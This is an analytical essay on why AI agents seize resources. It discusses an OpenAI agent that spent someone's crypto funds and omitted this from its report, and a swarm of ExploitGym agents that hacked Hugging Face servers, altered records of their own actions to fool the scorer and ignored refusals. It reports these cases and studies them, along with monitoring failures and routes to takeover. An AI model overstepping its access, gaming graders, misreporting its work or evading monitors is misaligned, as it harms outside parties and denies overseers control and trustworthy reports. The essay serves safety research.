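Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes some of the model's reasoning, including the question "But using public known key/funds ethically?" The model's answer was that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and the currency was worthless anyway. Its final message reported that the job was complete but did not mention whose account had paid. OpenAI discovered this three months later and concluded that a model may decide that spending someone else's funds is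 harmless, then spend them without asking the owner.

The needs of one job explain nearly all of this behavior. The model used the permitted sources first, spent as much as the shortfall, and kept nothing. Agents in the shortcut tests behaved much the same way when the official procedure could not succeed.

Score-seeking would predict the same behavior and also explain why the model didn't report using the funds, since a grader might mark down a job that somebody else's account had paid for. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, which is some independent reason to take this explanation seriously. But the model's silence is weak evidence for it, because a model that has already decided the funds were abandoned may see nothing worth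 reporting.

The model's restraint is evidence against a desire for currency for its own sake, or a habit of taking whatever is within reach. It is only weak evidence about whether the model had a long-range goal, because hoarding worthless currency wouldn't serve one. An agent with such a goal and an agent that only wanted to finish its job would both have paid the fee and left the rest.

The Paypers also describes an earlier set of six cases, which OpenAI published in September. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures it still couldn't retrieve. That case also began when the model met an obstacle in an assigned job. OpenAI warned that these reports can't be used to judge how often its models misbehave, so two similar cases are not evidence that most are like them.

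### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

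*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' motives. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts were too long for people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents involved were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The investigators warn that their AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they read about.

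The agents acquired internet access, other people's credentials, and control of servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. This is far more than idle processors or a test-network fee, and most of it belonged to another company.

Most of the agents on the board had tasks that they could not do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join, presumably because they kept looking for a way to complete their tasks after others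 had used up their budgets.

The agents looked elsewhere because their task was impossible, and they attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might have useful information about the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into their targets. They had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

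The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had, and the attack did not raise their scores.

This mistake makes the case unusually informative. An agent that cared about doing the task as instructed would have stopped when it concluded the task was impossible, and one that only wanted to find the flag would have stopped once it had it. These agents kept going for days because of a false belief about how they would be graded. Højmark and colleagues had to train beliefs about graders into their models to see whether the models would act on them, but these agents acquired such a belief by reading, and hundreds of them acted on it.

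Wijk and colleagues also looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when it gained the most recruits. They had an AI classify each agent's reasons for joining, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to a task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
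| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions, but an agent would want either the scorer or solutions to pass.

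The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials most closely match the theory of instrumental convergence, because they wanted things that are useful for many ends and often had no definite plan for using them. The agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that old logs on Hugging Face might contain something new, and that it had a large budget and could help the others. But the purpose of all this seems to have been to pass a test that would be over within days. Agents can evidently seek a lot of power to achieve a small, temporary goal.

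The agents' attempts at deception also suggest that their goals concerned the scorer. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, and signs of wanting to evade people were rare and weak. An agent that planned to keep Hugging Face's servers would have had more reason to hide from the company's staff than from the scorer. However, the investigators say they could not rule out that the AI readers missed subtler plans.

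### Where the behavior came from

OpenAI found early forms of the same behavior in the research model's training. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on a shared system asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. In another training task, an agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, but the software had no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time, and received its reward.

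Searching their surroundings and leaving messages both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, so habit probably explains why so many agents thought of doing these things when they got stuck. Habit doesn't explain why they discussed the scorer at length, or why they dropped some projects and took up others as they learned more. The best explanation combines three causes: impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another way, training had made certain ways familiar, and the agents' wish for a passing score determined what they looked for.

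A later experiment supports this. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. Such a drop is more likely if the agents had been trying to pass a test by whatever means seemed to count than if they had their own lasting use for other people's servers. Agents with such a use would still want the servers under different instructions, though they might hide this if the new setup made them more cautious.

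Nearly all of the 700 attackers were copies of one model with similar tasks, and they were reading the same messages. If one copy had a reason to join, most of the others had it too, so the attackers are not 700 independent pieces of evidence about what the model wants. Their number indicates how reliably the model behaved this way in that situation, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do in a different one.

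### Did the swarm have a goal?

The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", and in some ways the group behaved like a single agent. It divided its work among specialists and had coordinators. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

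The agents also changed their behavior in response to what they learned. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack until one showed that it could extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose above 90%. The main coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to break into. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted access only as a means would behave this way, but the coordinator's run ended soon afterward, so it may simply have run out of budget.

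Some agents put the group ahead of their own success. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for everybody. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Others volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own runs but could help the rest learn about the scorer. The volunteers could not use what they learned, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer. Simple score-seeking, in which each agent cares only about its own score, does not explain this behavior.

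Two agents' decisions indicate how far this generosity went. One had a very large budget left when the others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It believed that the scorer would disqualify it anyway, and it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The other had invented this kind of experiment and prepared one of its own. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting, after estimating that it had perhaps a 20% chance or more of spoiling its result and would be useful in fewer than 5% of cases. Both decisions make sense for an agent that puts its own score first but will help others when doing so would hardly hurt that score. A swarm with one overriding goal would have wanted both experiments if they were equally informative.

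The willingness to help may itself be a habit. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents on shared tasks and believes the unauthorized communication grew out of this training. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar suggestion from an OpenAI researcher but did not investigate it.

The agents also interfered with one another. One complained that another agent's programs kept blocking its own and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. Another announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Agents misidentified one another often enough that some began to sign their messages cryptographically. None of this rules out a common goal, since people who share a goal also get in each other's way.

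The agents' refusals are better evidence against a shared goal. On seeing the attack, one agent called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Some agents acted to stop the transfer of private data. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset because it would be manipulating a real person, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. These agents had access to the same board and supposedly had the same goal, but they limited what they would do for it.

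Refusal was uncommon, though, and often didn't last. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. One agent wrote that it should not harm outside systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. An agent that drops its objections when another agent posts "GO" does not seem to have had very stable preferences for or against the attack.

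Suppose a misprint makes one exam question impossible. A thousand students meet in the corridor, decide that the examiner's office may contain the marking scheme, and break in together. Some pick the lock, others keep watch, and a few who expect to fail anyway take the greatest risks. Every student wants to pass, which is enough to explain the break-in. We would need a further reason to say that the crowd itself wants something, such as evidence that it kept collecting keys after everyone had passed.

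OpenAI's agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. On July 12, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control shut them down. All eleven of the attack's leading coordinators had stopped by early that morning. So nobody could observe whether the group would have given up its servers after reaching its goal.

The incident also shows a weakness in one test that the data center's operators could use, which is to check whether resources from separate jobs serve one end. That pattern seems to count against score-seeking because each job has its own grade. On the message board, credentials found by an agent with one task served agents with hundreds of other tasks, but score-seeking can still explain most of this. Every agent expected the same scorer, so a way to fool it would have helped them all. The test works only if the jobs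 have different graders or the agents cannot pool what they find.

The agents as a group pursued an outcome for several days and adapted their methods to it. The evidence for anything more unified or lasting is weak. OpenAI described the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", which probably still overstates its coherence, since the records are consistent with many similar agents that had similar problems and a trained inclination to cooperate.

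### What METR had found before July

A few months earlier, METR had assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to detect or shut down. Agents frequently overstepped their limits on hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

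According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the assessment drew on more than 100 cases of cheating on tasks, 24 incidents from public documents, and two that companies shared anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. METR left out tests that researchers had designed to provoke misbehavior, so its list is closer to ordinary use than most of the controlled tests are. But METR could only know of incidents that somebody had noticed and written down. Companies could also have their private information removed from the report, or withdraw without any public notice.

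The Hugging Face incident fits the finding about hard tasks and makes it much more serious. As in smaller cases, agents that couldn't finish their task crossed a boundary to get what they lacked. In July, however, the agents also pooled their discoveries and took control of another company's servers. They came close to meeting METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had launched the agents but had not approved the group they formed. Its monitoring did not lead it to uncover their activities until July 19, eleven days after they had rebuilt the board.

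The finding about long-term power holds up better. ExploitGym was an artificial test, but nobody had designed it to tempt agents into seizing power, and the systems they broke into were real. If the agents had made plans for the servers after their runs ended, that would have been a clear counterexample. But the motives that Wijk and colleagues found mostly concern the scorer, the tasks, and the other agents on the board. The case doesn't refute METR's statement, but it makes it less reassuring, because agents took far-reaching control without any apparent long-term plan.

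The evidence is thinnest for the period between July 13 and July 19, when agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The independent investigation examined events only up to July 13, so its findings about motive do not cover that week.

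## Is a resource-acquiring agent safe if it has no coherent goal?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over another company's servers, apparently without wanting much beyond a passing score. Some people found this reassuring, since agents absorbed in a test aren't plotting against anybody. The reassurance depends on an argument like this:

1. An agent with an open-ended, long-range goal is dangerous.
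2. Nobody has shown that this agent has such a goal.
3. Therefore, this agent is harmless.

Even if having a coherent goal would make an agent dangerous, it is a mistake to infer that an agent without one is safe. Logicians call this denying the antecedent. Heavy snow closes the schools, but they can be closed on a day without snow too. An agent that seems to have no coherent goal may also have one that nobody has found. Something with no goal can still do harm, as a computer worm does when it spreads to machines that people then have to clean.

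### What each cause predicts

How dangerous the agent is, and what would reduce the danger, depends on why it acquires resources. The table compares four possible causes: a coherent long-range goal, score-seeking, a trained habit, and selection. Under selection, the agent is a replicator, meaning a version that has become common because acquiring resources gets it copied more often.

| | Coherent long-range goal | Score-seeking | Trained habit | Selected replicator |
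|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does acquisition stop? | When more resources wouldn't help, which may be never | When the score is settled | When the familiar cues are missing | When nothing is left to take, or taking it no longer leads to copying |
| How does the agent respond to correction? | Complies while it must, resists if it expects to win | Does whatever now scores well, which may include hiding | Changes in situations like those in the correction | Each copy stays the same, but variants that survive the correction spread |
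| Do separate copies cooperate? | Yes, if they want the same outcome | If they share a score or a grader | Only if cooperating is also a habit | If it leads to more copying |
| What would help? | Keep power out of its reach and replace it | Fix the grading and give credit for admitting failure | Retrain it on cases where taking resources is useless or harmful | Delete the copies and change what gets copied |

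These are tendencies, and real agents may combine several causes. Copies with long-range goals may not be allies either, because, as Carlsmith points out, each could want power only for itself, like clones of a psychopathic egoist. They might still make deals with each other.

Habits are probably the least dangerous of the four. Redwood Research suspects this because habits involve less ambition and may not persist outside the usual circumstances. But an agent that claims idle processors out of habit could do serious damage if those processors were a hospital's emergency reserve.

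Deleting most copies of a self-replicating agent may achieve very little. If operators delete 99% of the copies and the rest double every day, the population returns to its old size in log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 days, and the new copies all descend from those that escaped deletion. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, host Dwarkesh Patel worries that poorly secured computers will favor AIs that can survive and spread on them. He compares removing such AIs to getting rid of the mosquitoes in Florida. This is still a conjecture about future agents, but it doesn't require them to want to survive.

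### Which dangers need long-run goals?

The classic worry about AI is that a capable agent will seize power because power serves its goals. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists three sets of conditions for this:

- *Agency*: the agent makes plans that actually drive its behavior, sticks to them, and considers plans that involve taking power without permission.
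- *Motivation*: it cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it.
- *Incentives*: taking power looks better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative.

None of these requires a goal that stays the same across jobs. The required time horizon also depends on the agent's speed. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into extra computers, even if they would help. The Hugging Face attackers had days, which was enough. A faster, more capable agent could do the same with a shorter horizon, so greater capability can make a short-sighted agent dangerous without changing what it wants.

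Some parts of the classic worry apply only to agents with long-run goals. An agent that cares only about its current job has no reason of its own to behave well for months while it waits for a better opportunity. It also has no reason to sabotage the safety training of its successors or, once its job is over, to keep the servers it took.

Carlsmith's incentive conditions depend on how satisfied the agent is with its best permitted option, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. A simplified version with invented numbers applies these to score-seeking. Suppose an agent expects a score of *s* if it stays within the rules. If it breaks into the grading system, it scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Let *c* be how much it dislikes breaking in, measured in the same units as the score. It breaks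 in when *p* − *c* > *s*.

| Situation | *s* | *p* | *c* | *p* − *c* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Stays within the rules |
| Impossible job | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Breaks in |
| Impossible job, with credit for saying so | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Stays within the rules |
| The same job, more capable agent | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | Breaks in |
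| Ordinary job, more capable agent with a method it doesn't mind | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | Breaks in |

In every row, the agent's goal is a high score on the current job. Impossible jobs make it dangerous early because it has no score to lose by trying to break in. Partial credit for an honest report prevents this only until the agent can break in reliably.

The last row resembles Carlsmith's case of an AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little risk of failing and can probably find a method that doesn't violate whatever scruples it has, so even a slight preference for the result is enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks people have too often assumed this extreme case. In less extreme cases, Thorstad's point about conflicting motives applies, and an AI might not try to take over even if power would serve one of its goals.

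### From a test score to a takeover

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* develops this concern for a family of motives it calls fitness-seeking, which includes score-seeking. It compares these motives with scheming, in which an AI fakes good behavior throughout training to further a long-term goal that eventually requires disempowering humanity.

Score-seekers are safer in three ways. They seek something that people can easily give them. Each copy seeks its own score, so it should be willing to report another copy if that raises its own score. And they tend to get caught, because they have to act before they are graded and often disregard what happens afterward. The Hugging Face attackers fit the first and third descriptions well, since they were trying to pass a test and made little effort to avoid people's notice.

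They fit the second less well, since they helped one another and none alerted a human. But nobody had offered them a reward for alerting one. We don't know whether a copy of the same model, employed and graded as a monitor, would have reported the attack or helped to hide it. If the copy would have reported it, developers could use copies of a model to police one another, at least until the attacks became too subtle for a careful inspector to recognize.

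Redwood Research nevertheless describes four routes by which such motives could lead to people losing control:

- *Work that only looks good.* A score-seeker does well where somebody can check. Research on AI safety is harder to check than research on making AI more capable, so developers could end up with powerful systems and false confidence in their safeguards. Redwood Research considers this the main near-term risk, and it doesn't involve taking any resources.
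- *Changing motives.* One copy might adopt an ambitious goal during a long or very difficult job, then spread it to others through shared files or messages. This might have to happen only once.
- *Manipulation.* If developers can satisfy an agent cheaply, so can anyone else. A person or another AI could promise it a high score in return for its help.
- *Enforcing the score.* A sufficiently capable agent may find that controlling the people who grade it is more reliable than depending on them.

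The final and most direct route depends on how large the agent thinks its job is. An agent that has to fix one file can't take over a company before it is graded, but one that treats running an entire AI lab as a single job might have the time and the means. Redwood Research therefore suggests giving such agents small tasks, although this is somewhat less efficient.

The Hugging Face attack lends some support to this argument. In July, agents taking a hacking test attacked an outside company because they thought it would help them pass, though OpenAI's training had probably never rewarded this. One reason to doubt that trained systems would ever attempt a takeover is that it would be so unlike anything they did in training that shallower habits might hold them back. The attack suggests that novelty alone won't stop them. The evidence is limited, though, because the test was already about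 hacking. Nobody knows whether the agents would have done something more harmful, or less like their assignment, for the same score.

Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative and is somewhat skeptical that wanting a high score on one job would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. It also doubts that AIs capable of a takeover would still be score-seekers, since competition and reflection may by then have given them more ambitious aims, which would hardly be reassuring.

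### Cotra's warning and the skeptics

Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack, found the agents' motives much closer to what a takeover would require than any she had seen six months earlier. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a typical case of cheating used to take minutes, and the most ambitious cases in METR's spring report took hours. These agents worked on their schemes for days, gathered resources with no specific use in mind, and took risks for one another.

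She thinks the agents combined instincts from training with a planning ability that works for many goals. Like Fernandez, she thinks it makes sense to talk about goals when doing so predicts behavior well, but she warns against assuming that the agents want what humans want.

Cotra is most comforted by the fact that the agents hardly thought about people. But she doubts this was a fixed trait. She thinks that if the agents had read that humans, rather than an automated scorer, would check their work, they would probably have tried to fool the humans, perhaps by reading employees' messages and interfering with security logs. This would not clearly have been harder than what they did. She also thinks agents will quite likely be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company within six months of the interview, unless security improves dramatically. They could then recruit each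 new model as the company trained it.

This is a chain of predictions, and the first is about something the agents didn't do. It is plausible, given how much their behavior depended on their beliefs about the scorer. Researchers could test it by giving the same model a paper that describes human graders, but OpenAI has cut off access to the model.

Other commentators think the models' motives are the wrong focus. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She thinks describing it in terms of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue*, argues that the idea of malicious intent makes no sense for language models because their architecture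 is static. He blames the models' unpredictability and OpenAI's carelessness.

Khlaaf is right that better isolation could have stopped the agents' attack regardless of their goals. Newport's argument about architecture is weaker, because a chess program doesn't change its code during a game either, and it still picks moves that lead to a win. "Unpredictable" also poorly describes hundreds of agents that joined the same attack, for mostly the same reason, after finding the same message board.

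But neither skeptic claims that the agents were safe. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* answers people who object to any talk of intent by saying that a company can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them. The disagreement matters mostly for the remedy. If carelessness is the whole explanation, better security should be enough. But the researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

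### Acting before the cause is known

Developers have to respond to an attack before this argument is settled, and many useful measures don't depend on the cause. Carlsmith distinguishes *option control*, which limits what an agent can do, from *motivation control*, which shapes its motives. Revoking stolen passwords is option control, and it works equally well whether the agent is scheming, seeking a higher score or acting out of habit. In July, OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the research model, and delayed the training of its most advanced models before it had finished investigating why the agents behaved as they did.

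The case for acting early is much weaker for measures that change motives, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. The most tempting measure is to train the model against whatever misbehavior people have noticed. This may work if the misbehavior is only a habit, but a score-seeker may learn only that certain tricks no longer work, and a schemer may learn to be more careful. Redwood Research fears that repeated corrections of this kind would remove the misaligned models that are easy to notice and leave the ones that are hard to notice.

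Cotra warns that even discarding the bad examples can have this effect. Suppose 90% of a model's cheating is blatant and 10% is subtle, and a monitor catches 95% of the blatant cases and 20% of the subtle ones. The developer removes every case it catches and trains on the rest. If the model's later cheating has the same mix as the cases that slipped through, it changes like this:

| | Subtle share of cheating | Share of cheating the monitor catches |
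|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 88% |
| After one round | 64% | 47% |
| After two rounds | 97% | 23% |

The developer sees fewer alarms and may think the training is working. Cotra would instead use the alarms to find the tasks that reward cheating, repair or remove them, and perhaps restart training from an earlier point. She also opposes punishing the model, which some people in Washington have suggested to her, because she thinks punishment for failing impossible tasks helped cause the attack.

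Conversely, remedies designed for score-seekers may fail against schemers. Giving a score-seeker most of the score it wants, as long as it appears to cooperate, could remove its reason to cheat, but a schemer would accept the score and keep its plans. Using one copy of an agent to monitor another makes sense if each wants its own reward, but it could fail completely if they share a goal. Wijk and colleagues faced a version of this problem because copies of their AI reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

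A full investigation of the cause could also take weeks or months, during which a company may lose money and fall behind its competitors. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether specific training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned remedies address its causes.

The data center's operators could block the agent's access to unassigned processors right away, whatever its reasons for claiming them. They should keep an unaltered copy of the agent for testing, because retraining it could destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If the copy keeps claiming processors that it knows are useless, retraining the agent on such cases is a sensible next step. If the copy stops claiming processors once it knows they are useless, that retraining would probably teach the agent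 nothing, and the operators should look at how they grade its jobs and what it does with the processors afterward.
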